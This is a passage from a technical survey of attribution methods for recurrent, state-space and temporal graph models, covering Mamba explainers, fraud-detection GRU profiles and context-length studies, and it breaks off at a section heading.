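Many fraud systems model a network of accounts rather than one customer's history. A temporal graph network keeps a memory vector for each account and updates it, often with a GRU, whenever the account takes part in a transaction. Earlier explanation methods for these networks held the memory fixed, so they could score recent transactions but not the older ones that had shaped the memory. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) propagates relevance back into the memory.

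Their method, MemExplainer, first divides the output between recent transactions and the memories of the accounts involved. It then goes back through each memory's updates. At every update, the GRU's new memory is a sum of kept memory and new content, and each receives relevance in proportion to its part of the sum. In the GRU example above, the kept memory at step 2 contributes 0.72 to a state of 0.70, so it receives 103% of the relevance and the new content −3%. The method then divides the new content's relevance between the old memory and the incoming message. The message contains the other account's memory, so the method traces that account's past as well. The result is a tree of earlier transactions whose scores add up to the network's output before it is converted to a probability.

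Liu and colleagues tested how well a few selected transactions reproduced the full prediction. MemExplainer did better than four other methods on all nine datasets, and its lead over the second-best method was statistically significant in about three quarters of the comparisons. Two of the four other methods were designed for graphs that don't change over time.

The main experiments traced each memory back through at most five updates, so they could not identify a transaction from 200 updates ago. On two datasets, explanations improved with depth and then got worse, and on two others shallow trees worked best. Computation can double with each additional level, although ten-level explanations still took no more than six seconds. The propagation rules also assign no relevance to the GRU's gates, so they can miss an old transaction whose only effect is to open a gate.

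### Cost, access and weaknesses

The table compares the methods for a single prediction. A later section covers their scores on tasks with known answers. Mamba needs its own relevance rules.

| Method | Computation | Access needed | Main weakness for distant events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Derivatives | Near zero if the output or a gate is saturated |
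| Integrated gradients | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path | Derivatives | Depends on the background; needs many points if the function is steep |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass | Weights, gates and states | Result depends on the rule for products; cancelling contributions inflate scores |
| Contextual decomposition | One decomposed forward pass per event | Weights, gates and states | Credits other events for keeping a gate open |
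| Additive decomposition | One forward pass | States, gates and output weights | Gives no credit for influence on later content |
| MemExplainer | Can double with each level of depth | Weights, gates and a record of memory updates | Depth limit; gates receive no relevance |
| Sampled Shapley values | Up to 32,000 forward passes in TimeSHAP | Outputs only | Sampling noise; depends on the background |

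For 139 events, contextual decomposition takes about 19,000 state updates, compared with 4.4 million for Shapley sampling with 32,000 coalitions. An analyst can therefore run several of the faster methods and use Shapley sampling or reruns only where they disagree. If integrated gradients gives a distant event 0.40 and gradient times input gives it 0.004, saturation is the likely reason. If both scores are near zero, the event may still have acted through a gate, and replacing it in a single rerun would show whether the prediction depends on it.

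## Attribution in state-space models such as Mamba

In an LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the network's previous output, so an old event can influence a later one in ways that are hard to separate. The state inside a state-space layer changes only by multiplication and addition, so one can calculate exactly how much of each past input remains. In Mamba, however, the multipliers depend on the input, and attribution methods differ in how they assign credit for them.

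### The selective recurrence

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write a Mamba layer as

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$ and $y_t$ is its output at the same step. The decay factor $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, the write factor $\bar B_t$ how much of the input enters, and the read factor $C_t$ how much of the state reaches the output. In S4, all three stay the same at every step. Mamba computes them from the current input, which is why its recurrence is called selective.

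Each channel (one entry of the input vector) has its own small state. Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, give the factors for one channel as

$$\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t,$$

with a positive step size $\Delta_t$ and a learned negative $A$, so the decay factor always lies between 0 and 1. A larger step size erases more of the old state and also writes more of the new input, much like the update gate of a GRU.

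Substituting each state into the next gives the unrolled form:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = C_i\,\bar A_i \bar A_{i-1} \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j .$$

The product of decay factors equals $\exp\big(A(\Delta_{j+1} + \cdots + \Delta_i)\big)$. An event's influence therefore fades with the total step size since it occurred, regardless of the number of steps.

The table gives the weight $\alpha$ of two past events under three patterns of decay, for a one-dimensional state with $A = -1$ and write and read factors of 1.

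| Decay factors | Event 100 steps back | Event 20 steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 at every step | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 at every step | 0.00003 | 0.12 |
| 0.99, except for one step of 0.001, 40 steps back | 0.0004 | 0.82 |

The step with a decay factor of 0.001 has a step size of 6.9, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary step, so it erases as much as 687 ordinary steps would. It removes almost all of the contribution from earlier events and does not affect later ones. A model whose average decay factor is close to 1 can therefore lose a distant event at a single step, and to detect this an analyst has to check the product of all the decay factors after the event.

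### What the unrolled weights leave out

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) treats the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ as an attention matrix, like the one that a transformer computes explicitly. It compares a Mamba language model of 130 million parameters with a transformer of similar size and finds that their matrices look alike, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers. (A token is a word or part of a word, and counts as one event here.)

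Once a layer's factors are known, these weights describe it exactly, but they assign no credit to any event for setting the factors. Suppose an old event has left a 1 in the state of one channel. The next event adds nothing to that channel, but its values in other channels set the decay factor to 0.001, whereas a background event would have set it to 0.99. The output is then 0.001. The unrolled sum attributes 0.001 to the old event and zero to the next event, yet replacing the next event with a background event would raise the output to 0.99.

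The read factor causes the same problem. If the latest event raises it from 0.1 to 1, the contribution of the whole history grows tenfold, and the unrolled sum attributes all of the increase to past events.

Stacked layers also mix positions. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025, *LaTIM*). Only the first layer receives the events directly, and every later layer receives vectors that already combine several positions. Information about an event can move 50 steps in one layer and another 50 in the next, so the event can affect a position 100 steps later even if neither layer has a large weight at that distance. Conversely, a large weight on a nearby position may reflect information that a lower layer carried there from a much earlier one. Each Mamba block also has a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, and an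 output gate computed from the block's input at the current position.

### Holding the factors constant

MambaLRP adapts relevance propagation to Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started with gradient times input and looked for where the total relevance changes as it passes back through the network. They found that it changes at the selective recurrence, the output gate, and the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input.

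In the recurrence, the method holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ at the values they took for this sequence, so the layer behaves like an ordinary linear recurrence. The usual proportional rule then divides the state's relevance between the old state and the new input. The method also holds the logistic part of SiLU constant. At the output gate, ordinary gradients count the product twice, once for each factor, so the method halves them. An analyst can implement all of this by blocking the gradient at the chosen places and computing gradient times input, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

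Splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal works better here than assigning it all to the signal, the rule that worked best for LSTMs in tests by Arras and colleagues. The drawback of an equal split for distant events is that half of the gated product's relevance goes to the gate at the current position, even if the content came from hundreds of steps back.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing inputs one way starting with the most relevant, and then again starting with the least relevant. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves of the model's output. Higher is better, and a random order scores about zero. The text results below are for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

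| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention, combined across layers | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Hidden attention weighted by gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| Relevance propagation without Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

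Most of the improvement comes from holding the recurrence factors constant. Without that rule, the score on film reviews fell from 1.98 to 0.58 for the 130-million-parameter model, and the score on images fell from 4.72 to 0.14. Removing either of the other two rules had a much smaller effect. The film reviews are single sentences and the biographies are short, so the table provides little evidence about memory over hundreds of steps.

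Treating the factors as constants can also leave a distant event with no credit at all. The factors in a layer depend only on the current input and a few neighbouring inputs, so an old event cannot change a later factor within one layer, but it can across two. For example, a lower layer may carry a password change forward to the position of a transfer, and the next layer may then use it to raise the transfer's write factor. MambaLRP gives the password change no credit for raising that factor, just as the all-to-signal rule gave none to the moneybag in the coin game.

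### Sharing the effect among the factors

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet been through peer review, divide the effect between the factors and the content. Their method explains the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a background input. For a decay factor $a$ and an old state $h$, with background values $a^0$ and $h^0$, the shares are

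$$R_h = \tfrac12\,(a + a^0)(h - h^0), \qquad R_a = \tfrac12\,(h + h^0)(a - a^0).$$

These are the Shapley values of a two-player game between the state and the decay factor. The write term $\Delta_t B_t x_t$ has three factors, so any effect that requires all three to change is split equally among them. The scores are Shapley values only for each separate product, not for the whole network.

In the clearing example, this rule gives the old event a score of $\tfrac12(0.001 + 0.99) \times 1 = 0.496$ and the clearing event a score of −0.495. The next table compares the rule with two alternatives that Kakati and Puhan also tried, one that passes credit back using only the real decay factor and one that uses only the background factor. All three sets of scores add up to 0.001. The last column gives the rank correlation between each alternative's attribution maps and the average rule's maps on an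 image model.

| Decay factor used | Old event | Clearing event | Correlation on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (0.001) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Average (0.4955) | 0.496 | −0.495 | 1 |
| Background (0.99) | 0.990 | −0.989 | 0.54 |

With the real decay factor, the old event's score matches the change in output when background replaces that event alone. This factor is better for finding out what the state still holds. The average rule better explains why the output is so low, because it shows two large effects that cancel. But the score of 0.496 is not evidence of memory, since the state has kept only a thousandth of the old event.

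Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT on two sizes of VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture along rows and columns in four directions. They used 1,000 held-out images. When removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, the deletion score on the smaller model was 4.16 for MambaLIFT and 3.88 for MambaLRP, and on the larger model it was 3.81 and 3.72. When they were replaced with blurred pixels, there was little or no difference between the methods.

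Even the advantage with the average colour may not come from sharing credit. In tuning experiments on the smaller model, MambaLIFT with the average colour as its background scored 3.75 to 3.83, compared with 3.79 to 3.85 for MambaLRP, once both used a rule that strengthens the dominant contributions in convolutions. MambaLIFT outperformed MambaLRP when it averaged over four noisy backgrounds, but processing them one after another took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

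MambaLIFT can also add up the relevance that passed through the state for at least one step. Kakati and Puhan checked this memory share by rerunning the model with memory cut, so that each step received the background's previous state instead of the real one. On 250 images with noisy backgrounds, the scores attributed 30% of the output difference to memory, yet cutting memory raised the output by 29% of that difference. With blurred backgrounds, the share was 56%, and cutting memory lowered the output by only 15%. The scores added up correctly to the output difference but did not predict the effect of cutting memory. The rerun is stronger evidence for a claim about memory.

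### Contributions from one token to another

LaTIM measures how much of the vector at position $i$ in a given layer came from position $j$. Like MambaLRP, it treats the recurrence factors as fixed. It traces each token's contribution through the convolution, the unrolled recurrence, the output gate and the final projection, then computes the size of the resulting vector.

The SiLU function after the convolution cannot be divided exactly among the tokens that the convolution has mixed. Pitorro and Treviso apply it to each token's part separately and add the results. For two parts of 1 each, this gives 1.46, whereas applying SiLU to their sum gives 1.76. They also retrained a model without this activation, which makes the decomposition exact. Translation quality (83.3 instead of 83.4 on the COMET scale) and agreement with reference word alignments barely changed, so the approximation seems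 to do little harm to the attribution maps.

On a copying task, small models had to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the relevant token was always about 50 steps back. Pitorro and Treviso compared each attribution map with the positions that a copying model should use. For Mamba-2, a later version with simpler decay factors, LaTIM had an average precision of 0.86 and hidden attention 0.49. For the original Mamba, the same version of LaTIM scored 0.41 and hidden attention 0.36. MambaLRP scored 0.22, but the comparison is not quite fair because MambaLRP traces relevance through the whole model, while the other maps came from the layer where copying takes place.

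LaTIM also did best at matching source words to their translations when scored on its best layer. On a German–English set with human alignments, its error rate for a small Mamba was 0.46, compared with 0.84 for hidden attention. When the methods combined all layers, however, LaTIM's error rate was 0.68 and MambaLRP's was 0.50. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which layer matters therefore cannot count on LaTIM's 0.46. Agreement with human alignments measures how plausible an attribution is, and a model may translate a word correctly by using other parts of the sentence.

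A large LaTIM contribution in one layer shows that the layer moved information from $j$ to $i$, but not that the final prediction used it. The contribution is also measured by the size of a vector, which has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish support from opposition. The ALTI-Logit variant, which had the error rate of 0.68, adds up contributions to the output across layers.

### Influence on the state

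Controllability analysis comes from control theory, where it measures how strongly an input can steer a system's state. *X-VMamba* (2025) applies it to image models in two ways. One version uses Jacobians to follow a patch's effect through later states. The other uses a closed formula, which for a single state value is

$$W = \frac{\bar B^2}{1 - \bar A^2}.$$

With a write factor of 1, $W$ equals the mean squared state in Zucchet and Orvieto's analysis, because both sum the squared traces that a constant recurrence leaves. Computing $W$ from the factors at one position assumes that those factors never change, so a clearing step 40 steps later would not lower the score of the event it erased.

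In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) use an Influence Score that combines how strongly a token writes to the state, how long its trace persists and how strongly later steps read it. They compute the score backwards through the sequence and average it over layers. They report that influence in three Mamba language models is strongly biased towards recent tokens and concentrated in the middle and late layers.

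The recency bias is surprising for a score that sums over all later outputs. With 100 tokens, a constant decay of 0.9, and write and read factors of 1, the first token's influences would add up to about 10 and the last token's to 1, because more outputs follow the first. The reported bias must therefore come from factors that vary with position or from how the score is calculated, and cannot be read directly as a forgetting rate.

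The score also isn't specific to a particular prediction. It measures how much a token could affect the layers' outputs in general, so a token can score highly without having changed the probability of the word the model predicted. Content words ranked above function words in only one of the three models, which shows how far the score is from explaining a prediction.

### How far back trained models keep information

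Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to look for long-range dependence in the 130-million-parameter Mamba model. They gave it 127 passages of up to 8,192 tokens, had it generate ten more tokens for each, and recorded the positions of the ten tokens most relevant to each prediction. Most were among the last few tokens before the prediction, but others were spread across the whole range, some of them thousands of tokens back. In one passage about a music album, the model completed a sentence with the year 1972, and MambaLRP marked earlier dates in the text as relevant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that Mamba uses long-range information.

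The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. A top-ten list always has ten entries, even if the last few have almost no relevance, so noise alone could scatter some of them across the passage. A wide spread of relevance also does not show that a model is making good use of its history. Llama-2, a transformer, had the most even spread of relevant positions, but beyond its training length of 4,096 tokens it produced nonsense, and many of the tokens marked as relevant were line breaks.

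Ye and colleagues examined the hidden attention of a Mamba model of the same size, trained on 2,000-token sequences. They counted a past token as within a channel's reach if its weight exceeded 0.001. Most channels reached only nearby tokens. Others, which they call global channels, reached nearly all of the 2,000 tokens, but their reach did not grow to match a 16,000-token sequence.

The unrolled form explains this, because a channel that keeps 10% of an input over 2,000 steps keeps only $0.1^8$, or one part in 100 million, over 16,000 steps of the same kind. This decay firmly limits how far information can travel within a single channel. It is still compatible with the distant tokens that MambaLRP identifies, since information can also travel in hops across layers and a token can enter the top ten with a tiny score.

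Ye and colleagues then changed the decay directly. In the global channels, they skipped every token whose step size fell below a threshold, setting its decay factor to 1 and its write factor to 0. They chose the threshold so that the total decay over a long input matched that over a training sequence. Accuracy on a set of long-document tasks rose up to 4.8-fold without retraining. This is good evidence that fading states had limited the model, although skipping tokens also keeps unimportant content out of the state.

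Skipping could also help with attribution, because a skipped event, unlike a background event, leaves the state unchanged. In the earlier memory-cell example, skipping removed events instead of replacing them with zeros would raise the password change's Shapley value from 0.13 to 0.79. The 50 later events would together receive −0.18 because they let the memory fade. In a real Mamba model, an analyst would also have to remove the event from the convolutions and from the connections that bypass the recurrence.

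Results from other tasks give weaker evidence of long-range dependence. Pitorro and Treviso found that Mamba-2's focus on repeated words faded over a passage, and that the 370-million-parameter model often failed to focus on the right entry when it had to retrieve one of several keys. In several VMamba blocks, relevance passed through the state over an average distance of only 24 to 41 scan steps. Even these figures may overstate the reach across the image, because a row-by-row scan places a patch a full row after the one directly above it.

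Attribution can also suggest that a model took a correct answer from the wrong part of the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in up to 2,048 tokens of filler and checked whether the two most relevant tokens included it. In one case the model produced the right digits, but MambaLRP traced them to a room number that happened to match the passkey. Changing only the room number and rerunning the model would test this explanation.

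### Other recurrent language models and hybrids

The same unrolling applies to several other recurrent language models. Gated linear attention and the mLSTM layer of the xLSTM architecture both multiply a matrix of stored content by a forget factor and then add new content. Their unrolled weights also contain a product of decay factors, so an attribution method must either hold these factors constant or assign them a share of the attribution. In mLSTM, the output is also normalised by a term that depends on the history, so an old event can change the weight of all the others.

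Pitorro and Treviso expect LaTIM to extend to mLSTM and to DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues make a similar claim about applying their gate rules to models such as RWKV. Neither group tested these models, so an analyst should first test the adapted method on a task with a known answer.

Hybrid models such as Jamba, Zamba and Hymba raise a more basic difficulty because they combine Mamba layers with attention, which lets the model use a distant token directly when making a prediction. As with input-cell attention, an event can then receive a large and correct attribution score even though the state no longer holds information about it.

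Splitting the score into a Mamba part and an attention part doesn't fully solve this, because the same information can pass through both. For example, a Mamba layer may carry information about an event forward 60 steps before an attention layer picks it up. A more direct check is to block attention to all positions before a chosen point, then run the model with the real event and with a replacement to see whether the output still differs. If it does, some information must have crossed that point through the recurrent states or the short convolutions. Otherwise, either the original score depended on attention or the blocked model no longer processes the sequence normally. Pitorro and Treviso acknowledge that LaTIM may need changes for hybrid layers.

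## Reading how contributions spread over the past

After scoring every event, an analyst can plot the scores against distance, the number of steps between an event and the prediction. The resulting profile has one score at each distance for a single sequence, or one per sequence for a dataset, usually with a line through the averages. A steep profile may reflect short memory and a long tail may reflect long memory, but the shape also depends on which events tend to occur at each distance, which predictions the analyst explained and how the analyst averaged the scores.

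### The account-takeover profile

Bento and colleagues plotted such a profile for the GRU that detects account takeover. Their data contain about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% are logins, 20% transactions and 10% enrolments. On the test set, the model caught 79.9% of fraud cases with a false positive rate of 0.89%. The model scores only transactions, and the profile covers the first transaction it flagged in each sequence.

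The current transaction had an average score of 0.28, and each of the four events before it averaged between 0.03 and 0.13. Further back, the averages were close to zero, but many sequences had a high-scoring event 5 to 20 steps back. On average, the current transaction accounted for 41% of the model's score and earlier events for 59%.

Averages that look like zero can still add up. If the 41% is a ratio of averages, the total is about 0.68, and earlier events supply 0.40 of it. The four most recent of these earlier events supply at most 0.35, because one averaged 0.03 and another 0.06, so the older ones must together supply at least 0.05.

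Bento and colleagues take the tail as evidence that the GRU carries crucial information in its hidden state, a claim that the next section examines. But the tail is still recent, since 20 steps is only about a seventh of the median history of 138.5 events. Pruning also limits what the plot can show at that distance, because in half of the 1,000 sequences in the pruning test, at most 13 events kept individual scores. An average at 20 steps back therefore either comes from a minority of sequences or includes a stand-in value for merged events.

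Explaining only each account's first alert also favours recent events. The model's score was below the alert threshold at the previous transaction, so something since then usually pushed it over. A profile of later alerts on the same accounts might give more weight to older events.

### Two flagged accounts

Bento and colleagues also explained two single predictions, which have very different profiles. Sequence B is the 286-event history from the earlier sections.

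| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Length of history | 47 events | 286 events |
| Current transaction | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| 1 step back | login, little or no score | transaction, 0.24 |
| 2 steps back | login, little or no score | transaction, 0.089 |
| 3 steps back | login, little or no score | login, 0.049 |
| 4 steps back | transaction, 0.17 | enrolment, 0.48 |
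| Merged block | 36 events, from 11 steps back | 277 events, from 9 steps back |

In sequence A, the current transaction's amount was unusually high, and that one cell, out of more than 2,000, had a score of 0.21. The IP address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which fraud experts consider suspicious.

Sequence B contains an enrolment, a login and then a transaction. Fraud analysts know this pattern from many stolen accounts, where the thief changes the account settings, logs in and moves money. The current transaction has a near-zero score, so Bento and colleagues conclude that the earlier events were already enough to identify the account as compromised. Checking the model's output at the previous transaction would test this directly. Analysts can recognise the pattern in the raw data, so their agreement is better evidence that the explanation is plausible than that it is faithful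 to the model.

The five scores listed for sequence B add up to 0.859, more than the fraud score of 0.84. Since the background output cannot be negative, the scores of the remaining events must add up to a negative number, even after allowing for rounding. Together, these older events slightly lowered the fraud score, which a plot of the largest positive scores would not show.

The explanations also led to a finding that Bento and colleagues could verify separately. The customer's age had one of the highest average feature scores, and a later audit found a higher false positive rate for older customers.

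### What shapes a profile

Averaging the exact scores for the linear recurrence $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$ over many sequences gives, at $k$ steps before the prediction,

$$\bar\phi(k) = a^k(\bar x_k - b),$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the average input at that distance and $b$ is the background value. Suppose $a = 0.9$, transactions lie 1.0 above the background and logins lie 0.1 above it. If a login comes between two transactions, the scores are 1.0, 0.09 and 0.81, although the memory decays smoothly. The fraud profile has a similar dip. The event one step back averages only 0.06, less than its neighbours, and Bento and colleagues explain that it is often a login. Plotting each type of event separately would remove this effect.

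The formula also shows that the average profile depends on which sequences the plot includes. If the background is the average event and the plot includes all sequences, $\bar x_k - b$ is about zero at every distance, so the average profile is flat near zero even for a model with perfect memory. In the fraud study, the average is positive because the plot includes only alerts.

Redundant events share the credit, which can make their contribution hard to see. Suppose ten past events come from the same suspicious device, and any one of them is enough to raise the fraud score by 0.80. Each has a Shapley value of 0.08, below the 0.1 threshold that Bento and colleagues used to select important events, and occlusion gives each of them zero.

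*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) measured this effect with two noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing them one at a time credited the pair with only 50% of what the model lost when both were missing, while Shapley values for individual cells credited it with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

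Current features that summarise the past have the opposite effect on the profile, concentrating credit at short distances. If each transaction includes the number of days since the last password change, the model can read this from the current event. With a fixed background, the password change itself may then score zero, however much it matters for the outcome.

Sequence B may involve such a feature. Bento and colleagues found its location data suspicious because the locations differed from the account's earlier activity. That comparison requires the older history, yet the 277 merged events had a negligible joint score. A location feature may already encode the comparison, the effects of the older events may cancel, or the model may not make the comparison at all.

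### How averages hide large scores

The table shows three sets of scores at one distance, each from 100 sequences.

| Scores | Mean | Mean absolute score | Largest absolute score | Sequences beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at +0.30, 50 at −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100 |
| 98 at 0, 2 at +0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 100 at +0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the first set, the event matters in every sequence but the mean is zero. This could happen if a foreign login raises the fraud score of customers who rarely travel and lowers it for those who travel often. Taking absolute values reveals the effect but doesn't separate the second set from the third, even though a distant event largely decided two of the alerts in the second set. Only the distribution of scores distinguishes all three.

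Taking absolute values also makes sampling noise look like influence, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. If the true scores are zero and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean absolute score is about 0.04 at every distance, which produces a flat tail that looks like long memory. To reduce this bias, one can rerun the method with new random coalitions and average the signed scores for each sequence before taking absolute values.

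### Hospital records with a prediction every day

A model that makes a prediction at every step has a separate profile for each output. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) extended TimeSHAP to this case in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*. Their method, IT-SHAP, explains the output on day $t$ using only the days up to $t$, and a mask marks which days exist for each patient. They applied it to a GRU that predicts whether intensive-care patients will acquire bacteria resistant to several drugs. The data cover 3,502 patients with up to 14 daily steps each, and 548 of the patients had such an infection.

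Among patients who developed resistant infections, cultures of *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* in the first days had high scores, although those early bacteria were not yet resistant. Among the other patients, positive cultures of less dangerous bacteria were more prominent and counted against a resistant infection. The map for the whole population averages the two groups, so it shows only that earlier cultures matter and loses the distinction a doctor would need when deciding whom to isolate.

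The published maps give a single value for each feature and day, whereas a full set of profiles for 14 outputs would have 105 pairs of event day and prediction day. With only one time axis, a high score for a culture on day 1 could come from the prediction on day 1, which requires no memory, or from an influence that lasts until day 14. A map with event day and prediction day on separate axes would distinguish the two, because a lasting influence would appear as a high score for the same early day in every later prediction.

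The records also include summaries, such as the duration of mechanical ventilation and the number of neighbouring patients on each antibiotic. If a duration is a running total, its latest value includes the earlier days, so the contribution of a long period of ventilation appears on the most recent day.

### Forecasting profiles that are almost flat

TempShap, published in October 2026, explains forecasts by scoring each cell for how much it reduces the forecast error. The value of a coalition $S$ is

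$$v(S) = -(y - \hat y_S)^2,$$

where $y$ is the actual outcome and $\hat y_S$ is the forecast when training averages replace the cells outside $S$. The method needs the outcome, so it explains errors after the fact and cannot explain a live prediction. Its profile for a feature is the average absolute score at each past step.

These scores depend on the size of the error as well as on the influence of the input. In a linear forecaster, restoring cell $c$ changes the forecast by a fixed amount $q_c$. Expanding the square gives a Shapley value of

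$$\phi_c = q_c\,(e_0 + e_1),$$

where $e_0$ is the error $y - \hat y$ with every cell replaced and $e_1$ is the error with every cell real. Periods in which these errors are large therefore dominate the average profile.

Zhao and colleagues compared an LSTM, a transformer and DLinear, a linear forecaster, on three datasets with 24 past steps. Most of the profiles were nearly uniform. The table gives the centre of each profile, which is the average position weighted by score. Position 0 is the oldest step and 23 the most recent, so a uniform profile has its centre at 11.5.

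| Dataset | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, hourly | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Oil temperature, hourly | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

No type of model consistently favoured recent inputs. The LSTM on exchange rates seems to be an exception, but its centre moved back by 3.0 steps, to 11.3, when Zhao and colleagues used conditional replacement. Changing the background can therefore change a profile as much as changing the architecture. Each value comes from a single training run. A centre of 11.5 could equally come from a model that uses only the oldest and newest steps.

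TempShap can find a concentrated signal. In a synthetic test, Zhao and colleagues planted signals centred at steps 9.5 and 17.5, and the method located them at 9.7 and 17.0. Both estimates are slightly closer to the middle of the sequence than the true centres. The method would produce both shifts if it wrongly spread about a tenth of the total score evenly over all steps.

In a deletion test, Zhao and colleagues used TempShap's signed scores to delete cells from the most helpful to the most harmful. Accuracy fell faster than with the ranking from PAX-TS, a method based on local perturbations, in 24 of 27 runs. When they ignored the signs, TempShap did better in only 14. A signed ranking leaves the harmful cells until last, so they continue to reduce accuracy after the helpful ones are gone. But the advantage depended on replacing deleted cells with averages. With conditional replacement,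 the signed ranking did better in only 3 runs.

### How much context language models use

Researchers have long used one number, the effective context length, to summarise how far back a language model uses text. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) removed text beyond a given distance and measured how much worse an LSTM predicted the next word. Its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was within 1% of the full-context value with 150 tokens of context for newspaper text or 250 for Wikipedia.

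Words varied widely around that average. Determiners such as "the" needed only about 10 tokens of context, while infrequent words needed more than 200. The LSTM also used different information at different distances. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing them with other words did have an effect, so the LSTM apparently retained their rough topic but not their order. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two transformers, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Beyond a few thousand tokens, they match a distant token by its words and rough region instead of its exact position.

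Newer results differ on whether distant text matters, largely because the studies measure different things. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest context from which a transformer could predict the correct next token. In passages of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of the predictions. The study included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, which may leave out many that depend on distant text. More predictions needed a long context when the researchers required the whole predicted distribution to stay close to the full-context distribution.

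Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that predictions of web text kept improving with context up to about 10,000 characters, while the improvement levelled off for poetry. About half of the fall in average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty. Average predictions can therefore keep improving with more context even when most tokens need little.

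Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, describe this improvement with a power law. If $h(C)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the next symbol given a context of length $C$, the gain from doubling the context is

$$h(C) - h(2C) \propto C^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta > 0.$$

Under this law, a plot of scores against distance with one point per token makes the distant past look empty. If $\eta = 0.5$, for example, the stretch from 1,600 to 3,200 tokens back adds a quarter as much as the stretch from 100 to 200, but it contains 16 times as many tokens, so the gain per token is 64 times smaller. Summing the scores over ranges that double in width (1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 steps and so on) makes the total contribution of the distant past visible.

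These recent measurements all describe text and large language models, and provide little evidence about what a recurrent state retains. Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, provides some evidence about Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture. Jiang trained a small language model on 4,000-token sequences with a method that stabilises the gradients passing back through the states, and tested it on 32,000 tokens. Its average loss was only 0.007 lower than with ordinary training. On key tokens, which another model could predict better with more than 4,000 tokens of context, the loss was 0.024 lower. Key tokens made up roughly 1% of all tokens, so they contributed only about 0.0002 to the overall improvement.

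Jiang then removed all text more than 4,000 tokens back and restarted the model from a clean state. The gain on key tokens shrank to 0.009, which suggests that the other 0.015 came from better use of distant text. On a set of government reports, the corresponding figure was 0.003 and not statistically significant. The comparison also used only one training run per method.

Distant events can matter to a task even when the effective context is short. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading language models lose little or no accuracy when a program frequently compacts their context to keep it short. The compacted text can summarise distant events, just as a current feature can summarise a customer's history. An attribution method would then credit the recent compacted text for information that first appeared much earlier.

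### What to report

A report on a dataset should show the distribution of signed scores at each distance, for example with the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the individual extreme values. It can also include the mean and the mean absolute score, but not in place of the distribution. It should give the number of sequences that contribute a score at each distance, since short histories and merged events reduce that number. It should also specify whether it covers all predictions, only alerts or only first alerts.

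A report on irregular data should give distances in both steps and elapsed time, because twenty events may span an hour for one customer and a month for another. Separate profiles for each event type help distinguish the model's decay from the usual order of events.

If the method merges older events, the report should state where the block begins, how many events it contains, its signed score and the tolerance.

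## Testing whether the hidden state carried a distant event

Many accounts in the fraud study had a high-scoring event 5 to 20 steps before the alert. Bento and colleagues take this as evidence that the GRU can keep crucial information in its hidden state across steps. The architecture gives them a sound reason, because a past event can affect the output only through the hidden state. But a Shapley value averages over altered sequences, so it can be large even when the hidden state at the end of the real sequence holds no information about the event.

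### The argument from architecture

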